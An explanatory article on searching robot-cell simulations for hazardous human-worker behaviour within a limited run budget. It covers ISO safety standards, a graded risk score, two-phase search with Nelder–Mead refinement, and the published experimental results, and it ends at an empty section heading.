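# Finding hazardous robot behaviour in simulation with a limited number of runs

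## The problem: many possible behaviours, few simulation runs

Simulation-based hazard search checks whether a robot is safe before it starts work near people. Engineers build a computer model of the robot with its controller and safeguards (together, the system under test) and place a simulated person beside it. A search program varies the person's actions from run to run, looking for a sequence that leads to a dangerous state, such as a collision above a force limit. Researchers have applied the same idea to control models, to drones and to robot arms that run learned policies.

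Each run takes computing time, so the search has a maximum number of runs, called its simulation budget. A person can behave in far more ways than any budget allows the search to test, and such a search is designed mostly to deal with this mismatch. Industrial robot cells, where a worker and a robot share a task, are a good example of this problem.

### Hazard analysis and human error

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which that source puts somebody in actual danger. A fast robot arm is always a hazard, but it creates a hazardous situation only when a worker comes near and the arm fails to slow down or stop. Hazard analysis is the work of finding both. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, takes these definitions from ISO 12100, the general international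 standard on machine safety, and describes the procedure around them. Engineers first fix the limits of the system, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. Then they identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each and decide which risks they must reduce. They can't reduce a risk they haven't noticed, so every later step depends on the hazard analysis. If they add a safeguard, they repeat the steps, because it may create a new hazard somewhere else.

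Fenced robots are made safe mostly by keeping people out, but collaborative cells have no rule that simple. Some stop or slow the robot when a sensor detects a person. Others permit contact as long as force and pressure stay below limits that differ between body regions. For cells that permit contact, the analyst has to know whether the arm can touch the worker, which part of the body it would hit, at what speed and how hard. The analyst usually has to work this out before there is a prototype to measure.

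Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) point out in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* that the standards explicitly require the analysis to cover erroneous behaviour as well as the planned workflow. A worker may leave out a step or swap two steps. A worker may also do every step in the right order but walk faster than planned, or reach to an unexpected place. The two kinds of deviation can combine. A simulation of the nominal behaviour alone (the expected steps, carried out in the expected way) contains neither.

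A toy example from Huck's thesis shows how such a hazard can go unnoticed. A robot stands on a grid with a monitored zone in front of it. When a person enters the zone, the robot begins to stop, which takes as long as two human steps. A worker who walks straight at the robot spends two steps in the zone, so the robot has stopped by the time they reach it, but a worker who comes in from the side crosses the zone in one step and reaches the robot while it is still moving. The sensor detects the worker and the robot stops in its normal time, yet the shape of the zone, the stopping time and the route together cause a collision. Safety engineers call safety an emergent property because it depends on the whole system, so checking each part on its own can miss the problem.

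A person can easily spot this flaw on a small grid. Such flaws are harder to spot in real cells, and the tools in common use offer little help. Huck interviewed 16 experts from the German automation industry and then surveyed 28 more practitioners online. Most used office software such as spreadsheets for their hazard analyses. About half used commercial risk-assessment programs, which mainly guide the user through the procedure and produce the documentation. None used the newer methods from the research literature, and almost all said experience and know-how matter most. Huck acknowledges that the sample is too small for general conclusions, though other studies report similar problems.

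A checklist can cover general hazards, such as a robot crushing a hand, but it cannot show whether a worker who skips one waiting step will meet a vehicle coming the other way. Experience is also of limited help, because collaborative cells are still fairly new and firms often reconfigure them, with each change requiring a new analysis. Some cells also contain compiled third-party software or machine-learning components whose inner workings the analyst cannot inspect. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) also judge the procedures in current standards to be often insufficient for collaborative cells, but they rely partly on Huck's earlier work, so their support is not fully independent.

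### The standards in force

The main standard for robot cells is ISO 10218. Its second part addresses integrators, the firms that combine a robot with tools, sensors and fences into a working installation. The current edition of that part, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, so the integrator's analysis must include human error. It does not cover mobility hazards when a robot is mounted on a driverless truck or mobile platform. The robot-cell studies by Huck and colleagues cite the 2011 edition, whose British version is now withdrawn, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025).

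The revised ISO 10218 incorporates content from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, according to The Robot Report and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. An integrator today therefore works from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. However, ISO has not withdrawn the older specification. Its catalogue still lists the 2016 text as published, last confirmed in 2022, and has marked it "to be revised" since June 2025 (ISO, 2016).

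The robot-cell studies take their contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. The limits are in an informative annex, and ISO (2016) says in the introduction that it expects the values to change in later editions. If they do, a collision that counts as acceptable in a simulation now could count as unsafe later, even if the cell stays the same.

### Hazard analysis as a search

Falsification is the search for one input that makes a system violate its safety requirement. An algorithm picks an input, the simulator runs it, a monitor checks for violations, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next input. One violation refutes the claim that the cell is safe, but harmless runs cannot prove it, however many there are. Huck and colleagues state that their method can falsify this claim but cannot guarantee safety.

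Formal verification, the main automated alternative to simulation, can check every behaviour of a model, but the model often has to be crude to make this feasible. One case study that Huck discusses divides the shared workspace into a handful of large flat areas. A three-dimensional simulator keeps the geometry, the movements and the collision forces, but there are too many possible behaviours to simulate them all.

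Huck and colleagues write the search problem as four items, ⟨M, s₀, B, U⟩. M is the simulation model, and s₀ is the state where every run starts. B is the set of behaviours open to the simulated worker, and U is the set of unsafe states. The task is to find a behaviour b in B for which M, started in s₀, enters a state in U. Engineers can state the rule that defines U, for example that no contact may exceed the force limit. Before the search, however, they cannot list the unsafe states and do not know whether the cell can reach any of them.

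A behaviour b = ⟨a, θ⟩ has two components. The action sequence a is an ordered list of discrete steps, and the behaviour parameters θ are continuous numbers that determine how the worker carries out the steps. If a has m₁ steps, each taken from an action set A, and θ has m₂ parameters, then the set B of possible behaviours is the product of A^m₁ and an m₂-dimensional space of real numbers.

The published example has a worker, a stationary robot and a driverless cart (an automated guided vehicle). The robot machines a part and loads it onto the cart, which takes it away. Meanwhile, the worker walks to a storage station, picks up a new part, waits until the cart has cleared the area, walks back, puts the part down in front of the robot and waits for the cart to return. A sensor mat registers the worker's arrival, and the robot starts on the new part. The worker has four possible actions (walk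 to the other station, pick up, wait, put down), and the sequence has six places. The parameters are the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot on the table where the worker puts the part.

With four possible actions at each of six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 action sequences. If each of the three parameters takes only five values, every sequence has 5³ = 125 variants, for a total of 4,096 × 125 = 512,000 behaviours. If each run took one minute, simulating them all would take about 355 days. Huck and colleagues gave their searches at most 500 runs, roughly one for every thousand behaviours on this grid.

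The grid is also coarse, so it can miss a collision that happens only within a narrow range of walking speeds between two of the five values. Adding one more step and one more parameter would raise the total to 10.24 million. Many of the sequences are impossible, since a worker cannot put down a part that is still in storage, and the two-phase search begins by discarding those. This shortens the list of sequences, but the continuous parameters still have to be searched.

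Huck and colleagues aim to find as many hazardous sequences as possible. A sequence is hazardous if *some* allowed parameters make it end in an unsafe state, so it can look harmless at the expected walking speed and still be hazardous. One run that ends in an unsafe state is enough to show that a sequence is hazardous, but showing that it isn't would require ruling out every combination of parameters.

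### The risk score

Huck and colleagues compute a risk score at each step of the simulation to steer the search. The score depends on the robot's speed, its distance d from the worker and, if they touch, the estimated contact force F compared with the permitted force F_max for that part of the body. An arm's speed is that of its fastest joint, and a vehicle's is its speed over the ground. The user chooses the critical speed, typically 250 mm/s.

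| Situation at one moment | Risk score | Worked values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot slower than the critical speed | 0 | 0 at any distance |
| Robot at or above the critical speed, no contact | exp(−d) | 0.61 at 0.5 m; 0.90 at 0.1 m |
| Robot at or above the critical speed, in contact | F / F_max + 1 | 1.7 at 70% of the permitted force; 2 at the limit |

The score of a run is the highest value reached at any moment in it. The program uses the maximum because a running total would also reward a simulated worker for loitering near the robot without ever touching it. With several robots, the program computes a score for each one and keeps the largest.

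The 2021 paper does not give the unit of distance, but it is probably metres. Huck's thesis gives the critical speed for the same formula as 0.25 m/s, and if distance were in millimetres, the score would be practically zero at a separation of one centimetre and therefore useless as a guide.

For the contact force, Huck uses the two-body model in ISO/TS 15066, in which force equals the relative speed times the square root of kμ. Here k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and body part into one effective mass. If the worker cannot recoil because a table or wall is behind them, μ rises to the full effective mass of the robot. If the robot and body part have equal effective masses, this makes the force about 1.4 times as large. Huck calls the model strongly simplified but uses it because it takes little computation and the specification lists the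 values it needs.

A run counts as unsafe when its score exceeds the risk threshold, and the user picks the threshold to match the safety rule:

- With a threshold of 1, every contact at or above the critical speed is unsafe, however light. Without contact the score always stays below 1.
- With a threshold of 1.7, contact is unsafe once the force passes 70% of the permitted value. Huck and colleagues use this setting in their example, which leaves a margin of 30% below the limit.
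- With a threshold of 2, only contact above the permitted force is unsafe.

In ISO 12100, risk combines how bad an injury would be with how likely it is, but the score leaves out likelihood. Huck considered a probabilistic version but rejected it because it would need data on how often workers behave in each way, and those data would apply only to the workflow they came from. A score of 1.9 means that if a worker behaved this way, the robot would hit them at 90% of the permitted force, however likely that behaviour is, so people still have to judge the actual risk afterwards.

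Setting the score to zero below the critical speed is also a judgement, because it treats a slow robot as a negligible danger even when it is touching someone. That seems reasonable for a brush in open space, but it is harder to defend when a hand is caught against a table. Huck describes that kind of contact as more critical because the body cannot recoil, yet a search with this score gives it no weight if the robot is moving slowly.

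### Why a graded score helps, and where it misleads

The graded score can guide the search before any run ends in a collision. If the simulator returned only "safe" or "unsafe", almost every run in a cell with nearly adequate safeguards would be "safe", and the search would have no guidance until it found a collision by chance. For example, two runs without contact, with closest distances to the robot of 0.5 m and 0.1 m, would both be "safe", but they score 0.61 and 0.90, so the second is the better place to look further. Ideally, the score would measure how far a run was from the nearest unsafe state. That can't be computed without knowing all the unsafe states, so the score uses distance to the robot and force instead.

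The search needs a derivative-free optimiser, which works only by comparing the scores of completed runs. Many other optimisation methods follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, but no gradient is available here. A formula gives the risk score from distance and force, but those values come from a numerical simulation, and no formula links them to walking speed or the placement of the part. An engineer could estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and running the simulation again, but with three parameters, each estimate would take three extra runs out of the few hundred available. There is no gradient at all between action sequences, because there is no intermediate action between waiting and putting a part down.

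Such an optimiser depends on the scores it compares, and Huck names flat areas, where changing the parameters doesn't change the score, as a weakness to avoid when choosing a score. Taking the maximum over time can produce them. Suppose the worker passes a fast-moving robot at 0.3 m early in the run, which gives a score of 0.74. If a change of parameters brings a later encounter from 1 m down to 0.5 m, the score at that later moment rises from 0.37 to 0.61, but the score of the run stays at 0.74, so the optimiser gets no indication that the change went in a useful direction.

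Katranis and colleagues adapt the exponential formula for assessing recorded or live scenes. They add a factor for its steepness, let the score reach 1 at a minimum safe distance and set it to 0 beyond the robot's reach, so it is flat there by design. The cut-off makes sense for judging danger, since an arm cannot hit somebody it cannot reach. The original formula has an advantage for a search, because a worker 2 m from a fast arm still scores 0.14 and one at 1.5 m scores 0.22, so the search can use the difference to move towards more dangerous situations.

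Jumps in the score cause a different problem. A robot moving at 240 mm/s scores 0 at the moment it touches the worker, while the same contact at 260 mm/s scores above 1. A small change in the worker's walking speed may decide whether a protective stop has slowed the robot enough before contact. An optimiser that has sampled only one side of such a jump has no information about the other side. The jump at first contact causes less trouble, because the score rises from just under 1 to above 1 and the search keeps a collision once it has found one, though finding one may still take luck.

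A search that follows rising scores can also end up in the wrong place. In one of Huck's test cells, a sensor mat protected the front but left both sides open. A worker who reached in from the left met a part of the arm moving fast enough to exceed the force limit. From the right, the worker could reach only the slower section near the base, so the contact stayed below the limit. One search settled on the right-hand side and used up its simulation runs on permissible collisions there, without finding the dangerous collision on the left.

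### When the same behaviour gives a different result

All of this assumes that the robot, the sensors and everything else except the worker respond identically whenever the worker does the same thing. If the starting state is also fixed, the score depends only on the worker's behaviour. One run is therefore enough to score a behaviour, and an engineer can replay a collision to find its cause.

Huck and colleagues concede that the assumption may seem very restrictive, but they defend it for their setting because industrial robots usually follow a fixed program and outside influences disturb them little. When something varies noticeably, such as the payload or the stopping distance, they propose simulating the worst case, which keeps every run repeatable. This may also flag collisions that would occur only with the heaviest load and the longest stop, but in a safety analysis it is better to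 overestimate hazards than to underestimate them.

The defence is weaker outside the traditional robot cell. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists sensor noise and actuator variation among the influences that make robots behave non-deterministically. If a simulation includes such effects, the same behaviour can score differently from one run to the next. Suppose a behaviour leads to a collision in one run out of ten. It then takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the collision at least once, so 500 runs are enough to examine only 22 behaviours. The optimiser also becomes less reliable, because one behaviour may score higher than another by chance and not because it is more dangerous.

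## The two-phase search, step by step

Huck and colleagues' search relies on runs being repeatable, so one run is enough to score a behaviour. First, a script lists the action sequences that a worker could physically carry out, which uses no simulation runs. In the exploration phase, the program runs many of these sequences once each in the 3D simulator CoppeliaSim, with the worker walking at the expected speed and putting the part in the expected place. In the refinement phase, it returns to sequences that looked risky but stayed below the threshold, and varies speed and placement to see whether some combination makes them unsafe.

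The search has two levels because an optimiser cannot move gradually from one action sequence to another. The upper level selects sequences, and an optimiser at the lower level adjusts only the continuous parameters.

### Discarding impossible sequences

The script uses a finite state machine, which lists the states, the actions possible in each state, and the state each action leads to. In the example with the worker, the robot arm and the driverless cart, there are six states, each defined by where the worker is (at the robot or at the storage station) and where the new part is (at the robot, in storage or in the worker's hands). At the start, the worker is at the robot and the part is in storage.

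The worker can always walk or wait. They can pick up the part only when standing where it lies, and put it down only when holding it. The script keeps a sequence only if each of its six actions is possible in the machine's state at that point. The expected sequence (walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait) passes. A sequence that starts with "walk, put down" fails at the second action because the worker reaches the storage station without the part.

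Of the 4,096 sequences, 266 pass. The number is easy to check by hand, because the available actions depend only on whether the worker is away from the part, beside it or carrying it:

| Actions left | Sequences if away from the part | Sequences if beside it | Sequences if carrying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 |
| 4 | 35 | 61 | 74 |
| 5 | 96 | 170 | 209 |
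| 6 | 266 | 475 | 588 |

Each row is calculated from the one above. A worker who is away from the part can wait or walk to it, so the count for six actions is 96 + 170 = 266. A worker beside the part can walk away, wait or pick it up, so that count is the sum of all three numbers in the row above. A worker carrying the part still carries it after walking or waiting and stands beside it after putting it down, so that count is twice the previous "carrying" value plus the previous "beside" value.

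The filter removes about 94% of the sequences before the first run, leaving 266. With five values for each of the three parameters, these still give 266 × 125 = 33,250 behaviours, about 66 times a budget of 500 runs. But the budget is now large enough to run every remaining sequence once.

The filter removes only behaviour that is impossible in the model, so it keeps plenty of strange behaviour, such as a worker who stands still for all six steps. What is impossible depends on how the engineer built the model. This one has no state for a part lying on the floor, so the search never tries a worker who drops one. In his thesis, Huck extends the filter to extended finite automata, which are state machines that also track variables, and lets users exclude behaviour they consider unrealistic. These exclusions shrink the search space further, but if a user wrongly excludes a behaviour, no later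 run can reveal a hazard it would cause.

### Ordering the rest by error distance

In a larger cell, the budget may not cover even one run per sequence, so the search has to prioritise. Huck and colleagues start with the sequences closest to the expected one. Based on earlier research on human error, they argue that workers mostly go wrong by making a few basic errors in the planned sequence, and that highly erratic sequences are unlikely.

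The error distance of a sequence is the smallest number of basic errors that turns the expected sequence into it. The four basic errors are inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbouring actions. Every sequence keeps its length of six, so the last action drops off after an insertion, and any action may fill the free place at the end after an omission.

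The expected sequence is *walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait*. Three others show how the count works:

- *Walk, pick up, wait, walk, wait, put down* has its last two actions swapped, so its distance is 1.
- *Walk, wait, wait, pick up, wait, wait* differs in three places. Three substitutions produce it, and its distance is 3.
- *Walk, pick up, walk, put down, wait, wait* is what happens when the worker forgets to wait for the cart. One omission produces it, with an extra wait filling the free place, so its distance is 1.

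For the third sequence, the definition and the calculation differ slightly. Huck and colleagues compute the distance with an existing program for the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, a standard measure of how many edits separate two strings, which they describe as analogous to their own measure. A standard program has no rule about fixed length, so it counts the missing wait as one edit and the action added at the end as another, which puts the forgetful worker at distance 2.

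Under the paper's definition, 22 feasible sequences are one error away from the expected one. The plain string distance puts 10 of these at distance 1 and the other 12 at distance 2, including all three in which the worker leaves out the wait for the cart. Unless the researchers adapted the program, some ordinary mistakes therefore come later in the list than they should. This has no effect when the exploration phase covers all 266 sequences, but it could matter in a cell where the budget runs out partway through.

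The ordering is also the only part of the search that accounts for likelihood, since the risk score leaves it out. It is a crude measure because it treats all basic errors as equally likely. A worker in a hurry probably skips a wait far more often than they walk off when they should put a part down, yet both count as one error.

### The exploration phase

The program takes sequences from the top of the list and does one nominal run of each. If the score passes the risk threshold (1.7 in the published example), the program records the sequence as hazardous and removes it from the search, because more runs of it might find a harder collision but not another hazardous sequence.

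The nominal score of every other sequence is a first estimate of how promising that sequence is, because a near miss at the expected walking speed may become a collision at a slightly different speed.

The estimate is poor when the danger depends on timing. Suppose the cart crosses the worker's path ten seconds after a worker walking at the expected speed has passed. The two are never close, so the nominal score is low. A much slower worker would still be on the path when the cart arrived, so the sequence is hazardous, but its low score puts it near the back of the queue for refinement.

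### Choosing which sequences to refine

Huck and colleagues offer two rules for choosing which sequence to refine next. With strict priority, the program refines the sequence with the highest nominal score first, then the next highest. With probabilistic priority, it draws sequences at random, with probability proportional to their nominal scores. Suppose four sequences remain, with scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Under strict priority, the program refines them in that order. Under probabilistic priority, their chances of being drawn first are 50%, 30%, 20% and 0%. A run scores 0 only if the robot stays below the critical speed throughout, so few sequences should have no chance of being drawn.

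Under either rule, the program works on one sequence at a time. If a run passes the threshold, the program records the sequence as hazardous and stops working on it. Otherwise, it stops when the sequence reaches its maximum number of runs, which is eight in the published example.

The choice of rule matters because the runs left after exploration are too few to cover most sequences. If exploration uses 266 of 500 runs, the remaining 234 are enough for 29 sequences at eight runs each, or a few more if some pass the threshold early.

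Probabilistic priority can give many of these turns to low-scoring sequences. Suppose 200 sequences remain, ten with a score of 1.5 and 190 with a score of 0.5. The ten have a combined weight of 15 and the others 95, so the first draw picks one of the ten only about 14% of the time. Strict priority would refine all ten first, which is better if the nominal scores are a good guide. Random draws at least give low-scoring sequences a chance of being refined when the scores are misleading, as with the slow worker and the cart.

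### How Nelder–Mead adjusts the parameters

The program uses the Nelder–Mead method, a derivative-free optimiser from 1965, for the refinement. *Convergence Properties of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method in Low Dimensions* (Lagarias, Reeds and colleagues, 1998) sets out a precise version of its rules for minimising a function. The rules below are reversed to look for the highest risk score.

The method keeps a simplex, a set of points with one more point than there are parameters (a triangle for two parameters, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is one choice of parameter values, and one simulation run gives its score. The method tries to replace the worst corner, w, with a better point. It computes m, the average position of the other corners, and looks for a new point on the line through w and m.

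| Move | New point | When the method tries it | When it keeps the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | m + (m − w) | Always, as the first move | If the point beats the second-worst corner but not the best |
| Expansion | m + 2(m − w) | If the reflected point beats the best corner | If it beats the reflected point, which otherwise stays |
| Outside contraction | m + ½(m − w) | If the reflected point beats only the worst corner | If it scores at least as high as the reflected point |
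| Inside contraction | m − ½(m − w) | If the reflected point does not beat even the worst corner | If it beats the worst corner |
| Shrinking | Halfway from each corner to the best one | If a contraction fails | Always |

Reflection moves away from the worst corner, assuming that the score keeps rising in the opposite direction. If the result is better than anything so far, expansion goes twice as far. If it is poor, the step was probably too long, and contraction tries a shorter one. If that fails too, the method shrinks the whole simplex toward its best corner. These moves stretch and turn the simplex, so it can adapt to the shape of the score.

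Programs differ in small ways, partly because the 1965 paper left some details open, such as how to handle ties. McKinnon (1998), in *Convergence of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method to a Nonstationary Point*, points out that the original method accepts an expanded point if it is better than the best corner, while a common variant requires it to be better than the reflected point, as in the table.

An invented example illustrates the search steps with two parameters, the walking speed v in metres per second and one placement coordinate x in metres. The score is 1.76 − 4[(v − 1.16)² + (x − 0.38)²], and the threshold is 1.7. A real cell has no such formula, and the optimiser would receive only the scores.

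| Run | v | x | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.11 | First corner |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.53 | Second corner |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.24 | Third corner |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.66 | Reflection of run 1, better than every corner |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.69 | Expansion, better still, replaces run 1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.66 | Reflection of run 3, replaces it |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.34 | Reflection of run 2, worse than run 2 itself |
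| 8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.72 | Inside contraction, passes the threshold |

In run 4, the worst corner is (0.8, 0.2) and the midpoint of the other two is (0.9, 0.3). Reflection goes the same distance beyond the midpoint, to (1.0, 0.4), and expansion goes twice that distance, to (1.1, 0.5). Run 6 scores between the best and the second-worst corner, so the method keeps it without trying to expand. In run 7, the reflected point overshoots, so the method tries the point halfway between the midpoint (1.2, 0.4) and the old corner (1.0, 0.2), and finds the unsafe behaviour there.

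Apart from the first simplex and any shrinking, each step of the example takes one or two runs, which is typical of Nelder–Mead. According to the Scholarpedia article *Nelder-Mead algorithm*, many other direct search methods (methods that use only function values) need at least as many runs per step as there are parameters. This difference is a good reason to choose Nelder–Mead when every run is a full simulation.

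### Keeping the parameters within their limits

Nelder–Mead has no built-in limits on the parameters, so a reflection or expansion can produce a worker who walks at 4 m/s or puts the part down beyond the edge of the table. Huck and colleagues add a penalty that gives any point outside the permitted range a poor score, which steers the optimiser back into the range.

If the highest permitted walking speed in the invented example were 1.35 m/s, run 7 would fall outside the range. The penalty would make it the worst point, but the same inside contraction would follow, so the penalty would do no harm in this case.

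Penalising values outside the permitted range can slow the search when the greatest danger is right at the limit. Suppose the collision force keeps rising with walking speed up to the highest permitted speed. The simplex moves towards higher speeds, oversteps the limit, is penalised and has to contract. It can then approach the limit only in ever smaller steps, and with few runs available the search may end well short of the limit.

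### Convergence and its failures

Few theorems guarantee that Nelder–Mead finds the best point. Lagarias and colleagues studied strictly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have at most one lowest point. For a search that maximises risk, the equivalent is a score with a single rounded peak. They proved that the method converges to the lowest point when there is one parameter, but for two parameters they proved only weaker results, such as that the triangles shrink towards zero size. They left open whether the method always finds the lowest point of even a simple function like x² + y².

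Later proofs apply to a modified method or establish a weaker result. Lagarias, Poonen and Wright (2012), in *Convergence of the Restricted Nelder–Mead Algorithm in Two Dimensions*, showed that a version without expansion steps always finds the lowest point of a smooth bowl in two dimensions, such as x² + y². However, this version lacks the longest steps, which a search with few runs can hardly do without. *Convergence of the Nelder-Mead method* gives a general theorem on the convergence of the simplices, and the theorem's key assumption has been proved for up to eight dimensions. But even if the corners all converge to one point, it need not be the best point.

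McKinnon constructed functions for which it is not. One of them equals 6x² + y + y² where x is zero or positive and 360x² + y + y² where x is negative. Its lowest value is −0.25, at (0, −0.5). The first triangle has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and about (0.84, −0.59), with values of 0, 8 and 4.0. The method reflects the corner at (1, 1) to a point where x is negative. The function is so steep there that the value is about 9.8, so the method contracts instead to a point with a value of 3.5.

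The same thing then happens at every step. The corner at (0, 0) stays the best, the other two move towards it, and the triangle flattens onto the x-axis. The function falls in the y direction, so the triangle shrinks in the direction in which it should grow. It ends at (0, 0), where the function still slopes.

This failure requires a special function and a suitable starting triangle, and McKinnon proved that it cannot happen if the function is smooth enough. He also cites tests by Torczon and Dennis in which Nelder–Mead often failed on ordinary smooth functions, some with as few as eight variables. The published robot cell has only three parameters, but Huck and colleagues mention that an engineer could add more, such as waypoints on the worker's path. A model with several waypoints would soon reach eight parameters.

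These results have little direct bearing on the hazard search. A risk score can have several peaks, for instance one for each side from which a worker can reach the robot, so even a method that always reached the nearest peak could miss the highest. More importantly, the theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of steps, while refinement allows only a handful. The hazard search relies on the score improving a lot in those few steps, which has not been proved. Lagarias and colleagues say that the method tends to do this well in practice, and they call the reason for it the main mystery.

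### Flat stretches and jumps in the score

Suppose all four corners of the first tetrahedron score 0.74 because the same early near miss sets the maximum in every run. The reflected point also scores 0.74, so it does not beat the worst corner. The inside contraction does not beat it either, so the method shrinks the tetrahedron, which takes three more runs.

One such step uses five runs, and only the reflected point lies outside the original tetrahedron. The other four points are inside it or on its edges, where the score is most likely to be flat as well. The step also halves the tetrahedron's width, so the next reflection moves a shorter distance. On a flat stretch, Nelder–Mead therefore concentrates on the area it has already sampled, when it should search further away.

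Jumps in the score are less of a problem in themselves. McKinnon notes that the method's behaviour depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A rise from 0.95 to 1.5 at first contact has the same effect as a rise from 0.95 to 0.96, because either way the new point becomes the best corner and the next steps use it. He also reports the common claim that direct search methods are robust to discontinuities, but he does not test it, and his own examples are all continuous. The difficulty is reaching the far side of a jump, because a long step may pass over a narrow range of dangerous speeds.

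Replacing exp(−d) with exp(−3d) in the risk score for runs without contact would leave the order of all runs unchanged. Strict priority would therefore pick the same sequences, and Nelder–Mead would try the same points from the same start (apart from any effect of the penalty), because both use only the order of the scores. Probabilistic priority also depends on their size, so the choice of formula affects how strongly the draws favour riskier sequences. For example, two sequences with closest distances of 0.5 m and 1 m would have scores in a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 under the first formula and about 4.5 to 1 under the second.

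### What eight runs per sequence can achieve

With three parameters, the first simplex has four corners and needs four runs. A cap of eight runs leaves about four for improvement. A step usually takes one or two runs, so this allows two to four steps. A single step on a flat stretch would exceed the cap. In the invented example with two parameters, the first triangle took three runs, and the search needed all five remaining runs to pass the threshold.

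The cap can't stay at eight if the engineer adds many parameters. With seven parameters, the first simplex takes all eight runs and the optimiser never makes a move. With eight parameters, it cannot complete the simplex. But a higher cap reduces the number of sequences the search can refine. With 234 runs left after exploration, it can refine only 14 sequences with a cap of 16, compared with 29 with a cap of eight. A low cap suits a search that aims to find many hazardous sequences and does not need the worst version of each.

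The optimiser also starts from random parameters, so the nominal run determines whether and when a sequence is refined, but not where the refinement begins. Suppose a sequence scores 1.65 in its nominal run, just under the threshold. Strict priority puts it at the front of the queue, and a small change in walking speed might make it unsafe. But the refinement may start with a much slower worker and a part at the other end of the table, where all four corners score below 1, and use up its eight runs without getting back to 1.65.

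Using the nominal run as one of the corners would avoid this. It would also save a run, since the search already has that score, leaving five for improvement. A random start could still be useful, because the danger may lie far from the expected behaviour, as with the slow worker and the cart, and a small simplex around the nominal parameters would probably not reach it in five runs.

With so few steps, much of the chance of finding a hazard comes from the first corners. Suppose 10% of the permitted parameter range makes a sequence unsafe, and the four corners are independent random points. The chance that at least one of them is unsafe is then 34%, before the optimiser makes any moves. Eight random points, with no optimiser, would have a 57% chance. To be worth using, Nelder–Mead has to find the hazard in more than 34% of the cases where the first four corners missed it, since four more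 random runs would find it in 34%. If the corners lie close together, as they do in programs that build the simplex around a single random point, they cover less of the range, and the optimiser has to succeed more often to match random sampling.

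## What the two-phase search found, and how to divide the budget

Huck and colleagues tested the search on the cell with the worker, the robot arm and the driverless cart. They built safety defects (seeded flaws) into the simulated cell so that there was something to find. They compared three methods: the two-phase search with strict priority, the same search with probabilistic priority, and a random search. Each method had 300 runs in one test and 500 in another, and they repeated every test ten times.

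The risk threshold was 1.7. The two-phase searches had a split factor of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the budget was assigned to the exploration phase, and could refine each sequence for at most eight runs.

| Method | Average hazardous sequences found in 300 runs | In 500 runs | Gain from the extra 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 16.9 | 34.0 | 17.1 |
| Random search | 17.2 | 26.7 | 9.5 |
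| Probabilistic priority | 11.9 | 23.7 | 11.8 |

With 500 runs, strict priority found 27% more hazardous sequences than random search. With 300 runs, it had no advantage. Probabilistic priority found the fewest with both budgets.

Huck and colleagues write that probabilistic priority came slightly behind random search with 300 runs, but in their table it is far behind, at 11.9 against 17.2. Their description fits strict priority, at 16.9, so they probably mixed up the two names.

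At 300 runs, random search and strict priority found nearly the same number of hazardous sequences on average, but random search varied more between repeats. It found between 9 and 24, while strict priority found between 14 and 19. The averages differ by 0.3 sequences, which is too small to distinguish from chance because the standard error of the difference, estimated roughly from these ranges, is about 1.6. The spread matters more to an engineer, who will normally run the search once. Strict priority makes a poor result less likely, although the best random search found more hazardous sequences than any strict-priority search.

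All this matters less if the engineer only wants to know whether the cell is unsafe. One hazardous sequence is enough to show that it is, and even the worst random search with 300 runs found nine.

### Where the runs went

With 300 runs, a split factor of 0.6 assigns 180 to exploration. The search runs the 180 sequences closest to the expected one and never tries the other 86. The remaining 120 runs are enough to refine 15 sequences at the full eight runs each.

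With 500 runs, the same factor assigns 300 to exploration, but nominal runs of all feasible sequences use only 266. The other 34 go to refinement, which then has 234 runs, enough for 29 full refinements. The effective split factor is therefore about 0.53.

The averages give some evidence about whether strict priority won at 500 runs because it had explored everything, but not enough to be sure.

In Huck's later experiments, random search draws uniformly from the feasible sequences, so it sometimes repeats one. If the 2021 version worked the same way, 300 draws would reach about 180 different sequences on average, about as many as the two-phase search explored. The two methods tied at that budget. With 500 draws, random search would reach about 225, while the two-phase search covered all 266.

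But probabilistic priority also covered all 266 and found fewer hazardous sequences than random search. Both priority rules start from the same nominal runs, which expose the same hazards in a repeatable simulation. The whole difference between 34.0 and 23.7 must therefore come from the choice of sequences to refine.

The growth from 300 to 500 runs also suggests that refinement produced most of the finds. Strict and probabilistic priority both found almost exactly twice as many hazardous sequences with the larger budget. Refinement runs also nearly doubled, from 120 to 234, while nominal runs rose by only 48%, from 180 to 266. Complete exploration may have helped mainly because it left nothing to explore, so the search had to spend the extra runs on refinement.

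Another possible explanation is that the 86 sequences the smaller search missed, which are the ones furthest from the expected behaviour, contained an unusually large number of hazards. A search with 500 runs that explores only 180 sequences would help to distinguish between the explanations, as would a random search that runs every sequence once before it repeats any.

### How many flaws are 34 hazardous sequences?

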